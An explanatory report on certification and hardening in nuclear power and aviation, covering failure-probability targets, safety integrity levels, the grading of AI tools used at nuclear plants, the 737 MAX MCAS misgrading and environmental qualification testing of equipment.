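# Certifying Safety-Critical Hardware and AI Software: Engineering Standards in Nuclear Power, Aviation and Other Critical Infrastructure

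## What certification and hardening mean, and where AI software is in use today

Certification is a formal decision by an authorized body that a product or facility meets stated safety requirements. Its name varies by industry. For example, an aircraft design receives a type certificate, while a nuclear plant in the United States operates under a licence. In both cases, someone must identify the functions that must not fail, build equipment to perform them, and submit evidence that the equipment works to a reviewer who can reject it.

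Engineers developed these methods for relays, valves, cables and concrete, and later extended them to computer programs. Software that learns its behaviour from data is newer. Operators of most US reactors now use some form of it, mainly to search documents, and researchers have put one such program into the loop that sets the power of a small research reactor. How far the older methods apply to this software depends on what it does and what safeguards would keep its errors from causing an accident.

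### Who certifies what

The regulator is the public authority that can refuse approval. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian nuclear power, and its duties include granting licences, inspecting plants and enforcing regulations (NRC, 2026). The licensee, usually a power company, holds the licence and is responsible for the safety of the plant, including the parts it bought from others. Manufacturers supply those parts along with test reports and design records. In aviation, the manufacturer applies directly to the regulator for the type certificate, which in the United States means applying to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

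Committees convened by the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, write standards by consensus. These standards are voluntary until a contract or a law refers to them. IEEE Standard 603 sets criteria for the safety systems of nuclear plants, including that no single failure may stop a system from doing its job. US regulations already incorporate the 1991 edition. In December 2025, the NRC (2025) proposed to incorporate the 2018 edition by reference into 10 CFR 50.55a, the section of the federal code on codes and standards, which would give the newer text the force of regulation. A September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a policy group, gave 30 October 2026 as the date for the final rule.

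NRC guides describe methods that the agency's staff will accept for meeting a rule. One example is DG-1251, a draft guide on the power, instrumentation and control portions of safety systems, which the staff presented together with the IEEE 603 proposal. Compliance with a guide is not compulsory, according to NRC's *Guidance Regarding Radiation Protection for New Reactors*, so an applicant may propose another method but must then persuade the staff that it meets the rule. However, a licensee may commit to a guide as a condition of its licence, which makes the guide binding on that plant, according to NRC's *Guidance Development*. NRC policy is to endorse consensus standards in its guides where appropriate, so a standard can gain official standing without becoming law. The agency's reviewers work from a Standard Review Plan, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *On the Same (Nuclear) Pages*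 likens to an answer key because applicants read it to learn what reviewers will look for.

Aircraft software follows the same pattern. FAA regulations state the required safety result, the standards body RTCA publishes a development standard called DO-178C, and the FAA accepts that standard in an advisory circular as one way to comply.

Much of the US nuclear rulebook is being revised. Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. Applicants therefore have to check which text is in force.

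### One safety function, from sensor to control rod

A reactor trip is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. In a pressurised-water reactor, the commonest type, control rods of neutron-absorbing material hang above the core, and electromagnetic latches hold them there. Sensors measure neutron level, pressure, temperature and coolant flow, typically in four separate channels. When two of the four channels show a value past its limit, the trip logic opens a pair of circuit breakers, either of which is enough to cut the power to the latches. The rods fall under their own weight and the chain reaction dies away within seconds. (The fuel goes on giving off heat for a long time afterwards, and other equipment has to remove it.)

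Dropping the control rods on demand is a safety function, meaning an action that must work to prevent or limit an accident. The design favors safety because a power cut also drops the rods.

A random failure occurs when a part of this system wears out or suffers chance physical damage, such as a burnt relay contact or a drifting sensor. Engineers can estimate how often random failures happen because many similar parts are in service. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or training, such as a wrong pressure limit in the specification or a programmer's omission of a case that arises only during start-up. Every copy of the program will repeat the mistake whenever the conditions that trigger it recur, and tests that do not produce those conditions will not reveal it. Having four channels therefore protects well against a burnt contact but gives no protection against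 an error that all four share.

A common-cause failure is the loss of several redundant parts from one shared cause, and it can happen in hardware too. On 25 February 1983, at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey, both trip breakers failed to open on the automatic shutdown signal. Operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. The same type of small device had stuck in both breakers, partly because of poor maintenance.

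Evidence for hardware starts from the design basis, the set of events and stresses a facility must withstand, such as an earthquake with a given ground motion. Qualification is evidence, mainly from tests, that equipment will work under the stresses it may face. For a trip breaker, a laboratory might age a sample with heat, bolt it to a shaking table, simulate the specified earthquake and command the breaker to open while the table moves. Hardening is design work that lets equipment withstand a defined physical threat. Examples include stiffer cabinets and stronger anchor bolts against an earthquake, thick walls against an impact, and shielding against an electromagnetic pulse.

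Hardening a plant depends on how the threat is defined, and that definition can change even if the physical hazard does not. Under 10 CFR 50.150, designers of new US reactors must assess the effects of a large commercial aircraft striking the plant. The NRC classes such a crash as beyond the design basis, so designers may use realistic calculations instead of the pessimistic ones required for design-basis events. *Up & Atom*, a newsletter from the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the NRC has since attached a conditional sunset date to this requirement in response to an executive order on regulatory budgeting.

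A seismic test on a shaking table cannot show whether the trip logic is correct. Software does not wear out and its faults are systematic, so assessors use software assurance, which is evidence from development, analysis and testing that the software does what it should and nothing dangerous. For a conventional trip program, a reviewer can trace the requirement "trip when two of four pressure channels exceed the limit" to the lines of code that implement it and the test that exercises those lines.

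That thread is missing in a learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A neural network that judges from all the sensors at once whether the reactor is becoming unsafe might well raise the alarm sooner than fixed limits do. But a reviewer looking for the part that implements the pressure requirement would find numerical weights, and the plant records used for training would contain hardly any real accidents.

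### In service: documents, monitoring and traffic prediction

Nuclear plants now use AI software for work very different from that imagined job. IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI for their operations that year, and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the article at length.

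The Californian company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, in August 2026 with several industry groups. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), it consists of two assistants. The first answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The second searches records of past events at nuclear plants by meaning as well as by keyword. A third, for troubleshooting, is in development, with a pilot planned for late 2026. Atomic Canyon trained the underlying search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. Plants tried the assistants for six months before the launch. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, was among the early users.

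NIVA grew out of a system, announced in November 2024, that Atomic Canyon installed at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* describes the aim as cutting document searches from hours to seconds.

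Nuclearn, a competing start-up, has more than 65 US partners. Its software helps plants file paperwork with the government and find earlier solutions to similar problems. The company is also working with GSE Solutions to put AI into the simulators that reactor operators train on, as Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) reports.

According to IEEE Spectrum, both companies' language models provide information to people and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects that AI will not make operating decisions in either the short or the long term, according to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

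AI software that does not control a plant's machinery can still affect it if someone acts on a wrong answer. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA as a way to make better-informed decisions and solve problems, and Atomic Canyon's in-plant product draws on a station's own procedures and maintenance history. Buyers have also had little information for comparing such products. A September 2025 item on the web page for the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* notes a lack of standardised benchmarks for their quality and reliability.

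Machine learning is also used to analyze plant data. In condition monitoring, a model learns how sensor readings vary together while a pump or turbine is healthy, and flags the machine when the readings depart from that pattern. Engineers then decide whether to open the machine for inspection. A related program, ThermalLimits.ai, forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its heat limits. The reactor's trip system does not depend on the program. The same American Nuclear Society page reports that the developer, Blue Wave AI Labs, and two reactor operators, Constellation and Southern Nuclear, received a 2025 innovation award for it from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

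Eurocontrol's air traffic control centre at Maastricht, which handles the upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, similarly uses machine learning to predict the route a flight will actually take. Staff use the predictions to see which sectors are likely to fill up, while controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

The NRC handles all this under its existing rules. From June 2023 its staff checked the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides against possible uses of AI, and in October 2024 they reported that the framework was generally sufficient, with some places in need of clarification, as NRC recounts. That settles which rules apply. It leaves open how an applicant would show that a learned component meets them. (The agency's pages now speak of "super intelligence", or SI. NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that Executive Order 14434 of September 2026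 changed the term and that the technology is the same.)

### On trial: a research reactor and a test aircraft

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reported AI's closest involvement so far with a reactor's control rods. The laboratory, a US government research centre, worked with two universities on PUR1, a reactor at Purdue University in Indiana that produces roughly 10 kilowatts of heat, compared with about three million for a large commercial reactor. The team linked the reactor to computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia. They first adjusted its power remotely with an automatic digital control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, a program that learns by trial and reward, running in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system sent instructions to move an auxiliary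 control rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and nobody on site moved the rods by hand.

PUR1's own safety controls retained final authority throughout the experiment. In terms of the running example, the learned component helped with routine power adjustments, while the trip stayed separate and could override it. This arrangement made the experiment acceptable but also limits what it can prove. Holding a small reactor steady is weak evidence of how the same model would behave during an upset at a large one.

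Other nuclear work is at the research stage. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have combined PRO-AID, a tool that diagnoses equipment faults, with generative AI that puts the diagnosis into clear language for operators, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*.

In 2020, Airbus completed ATTOL, a research project in which an A350-1000 test aircraft with test pilots aboard used image recognition to help it taxi, take off and land. Of more than 500 flights, about 450 collected video for the algorithms, and only six tested the automatic manoeuvres. Airbus did not seek certification for the system.

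### Announced: AI-driven reactors and grid planning

Planned uses are much more ambitious than the trials. In February 2026, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) announced a partnership with the chip company NVIDIA on PROMETHEUS, part of the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* presented PROMETHEUS as the first demonstration of "an autonomous nuclear reactor driven by AI".

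The project's own descriptions are more modest, and they differ. In Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus*, "autonomous operations" means that software monitors the plant, detects anomalies and recommends actions under human oversight. Argonne National Laboratory, a partner, foresees software agents that manage routine plant tasks and alert an operator to complex decisions. This is a large difference for a certifier, because software that manages routine tasks acts by itself instead of leaving the action to a person, and somebody has to specify in advance which situations count as routine.

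The team has built a prototype of the platform, shown that AI could control a simulated small reactor, and installed AI-designed hardware in a working test reactor. It plans to deploy the production platform by March 2027. Much of the near-term work is in design, such as the partnership the reactor company Oklo announced in May 2026 to speed up its reactor and fuel design (Dalton, 2026, *Oklo And INL Team Up On Using AI*).

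China's counterpart is a road map for using AI throughout the life of plants based on ADANES, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System. The reactor has a subcritical core, meaning one that cannot sustain a chain reaction alone. A particle accelerator supplies the missing neutrons, so switching off the beam stops the chain reaction, much as dropping control rods does in other reactors. The academy's Institute of Modern Physics presented the road map on 17 July 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *AI road map unveiled to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems* (2026). It has five layers, one of which is control of the physical system. He Yuan, the technical director, said the approach would reconcile the opacity of black-box AI with strict nuclear safety requirements, according to the Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to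 Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026). The announcement offers no test results to support this.

The facility that is to supply them, CiADS, is still under construction and is expected to come online in 2027, according to The Star's *'1,000-year source'* (2026). *Beam trip compensation for high power superconducting RF linac and progress of CiADS* (He, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm for CiADS that readjusts the accelerator almost at once when one of its superconducting cavities fails, so that the beam keeps running. The algorithm is meant for reliable operation, and shutting the beam off when it must stop is a different function that would need its own evidence.

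The Department of Energy has published specifications for 26 AI challenges under the Genesis Mission, including grid planning, according to POWER. Grid planners study years ahead which lines and transformers a network will need, and they must show that it would survive the loss of any single major element. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, writes the planning standards for North America, and a federal commission makes them mandatory. A learned component could search far more combinations of failures than planners can simulate today. Conventional simulation can check the component's proposed plan before anyone builds a line, but that check will not reveal a dangerous combination that the search missed.

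## Setting the failure target and grading the function

Certification starts before any testing or code review. The applicant lists how each function could fail, rates how severe each failure would be, sets a tolerable frequency for it and grades the function. The grade determines how much evidence the regulator will expect. A function graded too low gets less analysis and less backup equipment at every later step, and nobody has much reason to re-examine it.

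*Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) divides a safety assessment into seven questions: what the system is, what it does, what can go wrong, what happens if it does, what could cause it, how large the risk is and whether to accept it. The answers to the first three are used in a functional hazard assessment, which sets the safety objective for each function.

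A reactor trip, for example, can fail in two ways. The rods may stay up when they should drop, which could damage the fuel, or they may drop when nothing is wrong, which reduces the plant's output and makes an unnecessary demand on the cooling equipment. The breakers that release the rods therefore need a very strict target for failing to open and a looser one for opening needlessly.

### The aviation scale and its one in a billion

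New US airliner designs must meet the revised system safety rule in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024. The FAA's accompanying advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one accepted way to comply and assigns a probability to each of five levels of failure severity. The last column of the table below adds the design assurance level (DAL) that aircraft developers normally assign to a function at each severity.

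| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously or fatally injured | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
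| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The European counterpart, AMC 25.1309, uses the same terms. The FAA added the hazardous level to its rule only in 2024, whereas European regulators had carried it over from older British requirements.

The bottom figure, one in a billion, goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. A new design should do no worse, so all its system faults together could cause at most one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that total meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave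 each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

European regulators wrote in an older version of their guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, that they assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". The starting rate is also uncertain. Vincent begins from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, which gives four system-caused accidents per ten million hours. This rate leads to the same target only because regulators wanted the new figure to be an improvement.

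Suppose that 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A failure condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring at least once in that time, which fits the FAA's wording that nobody should expect it in the life of the fleet. But if the design had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of accidents would be nine. An aircraft with 300 would exceed the original total threefold, even though each condition met the target.

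FAA staff keep the figure because aircraft built to it, with other safeguards, have proved acceptably safe in service. They do not treat it as a goal for the accident rate. Meeting the figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The most important other safeguard is a ban on designs in which a single failure can lead to catastrophe, however unlikely the applicant calculates that failure to be.

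The 2024 rule added a limit on hidden faults. Without it, an aircraft could spend much of its life one failure away from an accident. In one of the circular's worked examples, an active fault occurs once in ten million hours, and a hidden fault occurs four times in a million hours and can go undetected for 1,000 hours. On a flight of two and a half hours, the chance of the active fault is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the chance that the hidden fault is already present is 4 × 10⁻³. The chance of both is 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the target. The design still doesn't comply, because the hidden fault's probability may not exceed one in 1,000.

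These calculations cover parts that break. For design errors in complex systems, the FAA asks for a rigorous development process, with more rigor where a failure would be more severe. It leaves open whether anyone could show that software meets such a failure rate.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Chemical plants use a sector-specific version of it, and railways and machine builders have related standards. IEC 61508 ties each safety integrity level (SIL) to a range of failure rates, and the measure depends on how often the safety function has to act. The measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for a function that acts no more than once a year, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for one that acts more often or continuously.

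| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year, so a given level corresponds to about the same accident rate in either mode if the demand comes once a year. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure is at the strictest end of SIL 4.

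An engineer divides the tolerable accident frequency by the frequency of demands to get a shutdown system's required PFD, which determines its SIL. If a chemical reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year and the owner will tolerate one failed shutdown in 20,000 years, the PFD must be 1/20,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is SIL 4. Process engineers rarely ask for SIL 4 from a single system. They prefer to install two independent shutdown systems, each with a PFD of about 7 × 10⁻³ (SIL 2). The product of the two PFDs meets the target, provided that no common cause can disable both systems. At Salem in 1983, where both trip breakers stuck, multiplying their PFDs would have given a figure that was far too low.

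### Nuclear grades: safety role and risk significance

Nuclear regulators grade a function mainly by its purpose. The international standard IEC 61226 sorts functions into Categories A, B and C. Category A functions play the principal role in bringing the plant to a safe state after a design-basis accident, and reactor trip is the typical example. Category B functions support Category A functions or keep a disturbance from growing to the point where those are needed. Category C functions make lesser contributions to safety. The category determines which design rules apply, including how much redundancy the equipment must have.

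The United States has traditionally classified nuclear plant equipment as either "safety-related" or not. A regulation, 10 CFR 50.69, lets a plant also classify equipment by its significance to the plant's overall risk, which yields four classes. RISC-1 equipment is safety-related and highly significant to risk. RISC-2 equipment is just as significant but is not designated safety-related. RISC-3 equipment is safety-related but contributes little to risk, and RISC-4 equipment is neither safety-related nor significant to risk. A plant that adopts the scheme can relax some special requirements for RISC-3 equipment but must give more attention to RISC-2 equipment.

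Analysts work out a component's significance using a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. They assume that one component has failed and see how much the estimate rises. Under common industry guidance, a component counts as significant if its failure would more than double the frequency of core damage, or if combinations of failures that include it account for more than half a per cent of that frequency. The methods are still developing, and in August 2023 the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, asked the NRC to approve a refined way of categorising components that hold pressure, such as pipes.

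### Grading AI without a failure rate

There is no accepted failure rate for a learned component, so regulators propose grading AI by other features. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sets out a matrix that grades AI by its degree of autonomy and by how badly its failure could affect safety or security. The paper is a statement of principles rather than regulatory guidance, and its matrix does not specify how to quantify the risk.

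The regulators foresee more flexibility where failure matters little and a person makes the decision. Where failure matters little but the AI acts with little supervision, people have less time to correct it, and the owner must keep the model from degrading. An AI system that helps engineers design or maintain safety equipment has high significance and low autonomy. Somebody can check its output before it is used, but a missed error could be serious, so the check must be robust. The most demanding case is AI that runs control or protection algorithms. A person may be unable to verify each output in time, so either the AI must work or something more robust must catch its failure.

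A low rating on this matrix can be misleading. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC imagine an AI system that studies maintenance data for a plant's turbine, which is not safety equipment, and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often. Each turbine trip can cause a reactor trip, so the safety systems have to act more often than their designers intended. In IEC 61508 terms, the PFD stays the same but demands become more frequent, so the accident frequency rises in proportion.

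Adelard, a British safety consultancy, went further for the UK regulator in Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026). It rates autonomy on a four-step scale. AI that gives information or advice rates low, AI with limited control rates medium, and fully autonomous AI rates high. A separate table combines the effect on safety functions with whether anyone would notice the error:

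| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Errors undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

A detectable error is one that a conventional monitor would catch or a person would find obvious, such as a temperature forecast far outside the physical range. An undetectable error is plausible but wrong, and may go unnoticed until it begins to damage other parts of the plant. This distinction is the most useful addition in any of the AI schemes, since a learned component can give a wrong answer that looks just like a right one. The grade therefore depends on the whole arrangement, and adding a good independent sensor could move the same model from high to medium.

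Adelard deliberately left frequency out of the table because it considers the chance of failure on unfamiliar data very hard to estimate, and that chance may change whenever the owner retrains the model.

The route map then proposes four stages of deployment, beginning with the easiest to justify:

1. **Minimal safety risk.** The owner can show that the AI does not interfere with safety functions. Examples are maintenance predictions, sorting of alarms and chat assistants for operators or designers.
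2. **Safety-related, but easy to bound.** The AI might adjust equipment within hard limits, or command a trip with a conventional trip system or an operator as backup.
3. **Safety-related and hard to bound.** Conventional devices cannot fully check the AI, but the plant has a safe state to fall back on. A deep neural network might make the decisions while a simple decision tree checks them.
4. **Safety-critical, under tight constraints.** The owner must argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard notes that constraints strict enough to make the AI acceptable might also remove its advantage over ordinary equipment.

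The consultancy judged in March 2026 that the nuclear industry was still near the beginning of this work. It expects the first low-integrity uses to be accepted in a phase lasting one to five years, and critical uses to become justifiable in a phase lasting three to ten years. Progress in AI may not shorten these phases much, because they depend on how quickly the industry develops ways to assure AI.

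The NRC has addressed a narrower problem, monitoring equipment for signs of wear. Its staff published a report on a "risk-informed graded approach" in February 2026, and a branch chief outlined it at a public meeting that May (Iyengar, 2026, in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*). Four factors determine how closely a reviewer looks: the equipment's RISC class; whether the software describes the equipment's state, diagnoses a fault or predicts one; the consequences of a software failure, such as an incorrect action or a malfunction; and whether the method is proven or novel. Participants at the meeting also raised the question of how far the agency's oversight extends to monitoring equipment that is not safety-related, such as the turbine. According to NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), the agency was preparing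 for applications under many requirements, with particular attention to the periodic testing of components.

### One AI function under every scheme

A learned component might, for example, monitor the vibration and temperature of an auxiliary feedwater pump. The pump stands idle until the normal water supply to the steam generators fails, then helps remove the heat that the fuel gives off after a reactor trip. Staff test it every three months. The software would predict the pump's condition and advise an engineer that the next test can wait.

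For standby equipment such as the pump, the average PFD is roughly the rate of hidden failures multiplied by half the time between tests. If the pump has two hidden failures per million hours, testing it every 2,190 hours gives a PFD of about 2.2 × 10⁻³, which is within SIL 2. If the engineer repeatedly accepts the advice and tests the pump only every two years, and the software misses the failures that a test would have found, the PFD rises to about 1.8 × 10⁻², which is SIL 1.

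| Scheme | Grade for the pump adviser |
|---|---|
| Aviation scale, by analogy | A missed fault is a hidden failure in equipment that must work after an accident, so the one-in-1,000 cap would apply if its loss could complete a catastrophe |
| IEC 61508 | The adviser has no SIL unless it takes part in the safety function, but the pump can drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1 |
| Nuclear safety category | The pump's function is typically in the highest category, while the adviser may fall outside the categories |
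| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | High significance, low autonomy: check robustly before acting |
| Adelard, by autonomy | Low, because it only advises |
| Adelard, by consequence | High, if a missed fault looks like a healthy pump |
| NRC graded approach | Near the top: probably RISC-1, predictive, able to prompt an incorrect action, and novel |

Grades for the same software range from ungraded to high. They are low when based on what the software is permitted to do and high when based on what happens if people believe it when it is wrong. The higher grade is sounder here because the engineer sees the same sensor readings as the software and may have no other way to know that the pump has failed. Adelard itself warns that an advisory system can pose a high risk if it could mislead operators about critical decisions. Its first deployment stage includes maintenance predictions, but only for AI that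 does not affect safety functions, which is hard to claim once the plant reschedules tests on the software's advice. A low grade would be reasonable if the plant used the software to look for early faults and kept testing every three months.

### How the 737 MAX got the wrong grade

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor reported too high an angle. MCAS was conventional software and did what its specification required.

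In its hazard assessment, Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and as hazardous only in extreme manoeuvres. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement as a familiar kind of trim malfunction and begin to correct it within about four seconds.

The major rating given to MCAS allows one failure in 100,000 flight hours and did not require the detailed failure analysis that a more severe rating would have. The ban on single failures also did not apply, because it covers only catastrophic conditions. Boeing let MCAS rely on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the tail movement it could command in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the rating did not change.

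On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading set off the same function on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about the pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong, and that those assumptions had made the single sensor look acceptable. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that, in the simulator tests behind the rating, Boeing had simulated only the unwanted tail movement. In flight, a false angle reading also shook the pilot's control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms, while MCAS could act again after each correction. A congressional inquiry found that in 2012 a Boeing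 test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor. Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares readings from both sensors, lets MCAS act only once for each high-angle event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

Regulators had reason to distrust such assumptions. In its guidance on flight-deck equipment, *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, EASA notes that designers had sometimes kept features known to provoke pilot error and relied, often inappropriately, on training or procedures to compensate. After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times, and the 2024 circular does so. An applicant who relies on the crew must now verify that the warning appears, that pilots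 will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. FAA staff still do not consider it feasible to put a probability on pilot error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that pilots respond correctly.

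## Testing and hardening hardware against physical stress

Once an applicant has graded a safety function, it has to show that the equipment will still perform that function under the worst conditions in the design basis. For hardware, most of this evidence comes from qualification tests on a sample of the product. A whole containment building or power grid is too large for a test chamber, so engineers calculate its response and test parts of the calculation.

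### What the nuclear rule requires

A pressure transmitter inside the containment building, the sealed structure around a reactor, turns coolant pressure into an electrical signal for the trip logic. Operators also need its reading after an accident, so it has to keep working if a coolant pipe breaks and hot steam fills the building.

The US rule for such equipment is 10 CFR 50.49, which eCFR's *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants* gives in full. The licensee must list the equipment and record the temperature, pressure, humidity, radiation, chemicals and flooding that each item may be exposed to at its location. The temperature and pressure records must show how conditions would change over time during the most severe design-basis accident in which the item must work. The radiation dose is the total from normal operation over the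 item's installed life plus the dose from that accident. The licensee must also add margins to account for uncertainties such as differences between production units and errors in test instruments.

The rule accepts four kinds of evidence: a test of an identical item, a test of a similar item, experience with identical or similar equipment under similar conditions, and analysis combined with partial test data, but not analysis alone. It does not cover earthquakes, which come under separate requirements, or equipment in a mild environment, meaning one where conditions during an accident are little worse than normal. Trip breakers are usually outside containment, in a mild environment.

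The joint standard IEC/IEEE 60780-323 sets out the detailed method, and NRC guidance endorses it with some clarifications and exceptions. According to the abstract of IEC/IEEE's *Nuclear facilities* (2016), one purpose of the standard is to reduce common-cause failures due to environmental conditions, such as the same steam disabling four identical transmitters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1998) called a lack of qualified equipment a common weakness of plants built to earlier standards.

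### Ageing a sample by forty years

An accident may happen in the last year of a transmitter's life, when heat and radiation have made its seals and cable insulation brittle. The rule therefore requires the laboratory to bring the sample to its end-of-life condition before the accident test. Since nobody can wait 40 years, technicians heat the sample in an oven. The Arrhenius formula, which describes how temperature speeds up a chemical reaction, gives the time it has to stay there:

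t(test) = t(service) × exp[(E/k) × (1/T(test) − 1/T(service))]

Here E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction responds to temperature; k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin); and the temperatures are in kelvin.

Suppose the transmitter will spend 40 years, or 14,610 days, at 50°C (323 K), and the test oven is at 120°C (393 K). With an activation energy of 1.0 electronvolt (eV), ageing is about 598 times faster in the oven, so the test takes about 24 days. With 0.8 eV, ageing is about 167 times faster, and the test takes about 88 days.

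If the true activation energy is 0.8 eV, a laboratory that assumes 1.0 eV and stops after 24 days has aged the sample by only about 11 years. If the transmitter's corner of the building is at 55°C, then at 1.0 eV the 24-day test covers 23 years of service instead of 40. Neither mistake would show in the test records, because the oven held the planned temperature for the planned time. The sample would then pass its accident test in better condition than the installed transmitters will be in when they are needed.

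Engineers estimate the activation energy by ageing the material at several high temperatures and extending the trend down to the service temperature. A transmitter contains several materials with different activation energies, and using the lowest gives the longest and safest test. The NRC accepts the Arrhenius method for setting a qualified life but says it has no specific guidance on how to apply it. In a 1985 licensing case over the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina, the method was accepted partly because a surveillance programme would check the equipment as it aged.

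Hotter ovens save time but can invalidate the test. White and Konnik, who led the working group on the joint standard, explain in *IEEE 323-2003 to IEC/IEEE 6078-323* (2017) that a laboratory may not use temperatures that change the nature of the material. Insulation that melts at the test temperature, for example, is no longer undergoing the slow oxidation it would undergo in the plant. Speeding up radiation exposure causes a similar problem. Oxygen needs time to diffuse into a plastic, so a dose delivered in days may do less damage than the same dose spread over decades. To compensate, the standard calls for a higher total dose.

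Since the forecast may be wrong, the standard lets a plant track a qualified condition as well as a qualified life. A plant might remove a length of cable every few years, measure how far its insulation stretches before breaking, and compare the result with the sample that passed the accident test. White and Konnik note that this reassessment can shorten the qualified life as well as extend it. If it is impractical to age a sample to the full installed life, the rule permits a shorter life. At the end of that shorter life, the plant must replace or refurbish the item unless further evidence supports keeping it.

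### Earthquake, steam and the final check

After exposure to heat and radiation, the aged sample goes onto a shaking table. IEEE 344, the standard for seismic qualification, starts from a required response spectrum, a curve showing the peak acceleration that a simple oscillator of each frequency would reach where the equipment is mounted. This curve differs from the one at ground level because the building amplifies some frequencies. The table's motion must produce a spectrum at least as high as the required one. A typical programme simulates five smaller earthquakes and then the safe shutdown earthquake, the strongest in the design basis.

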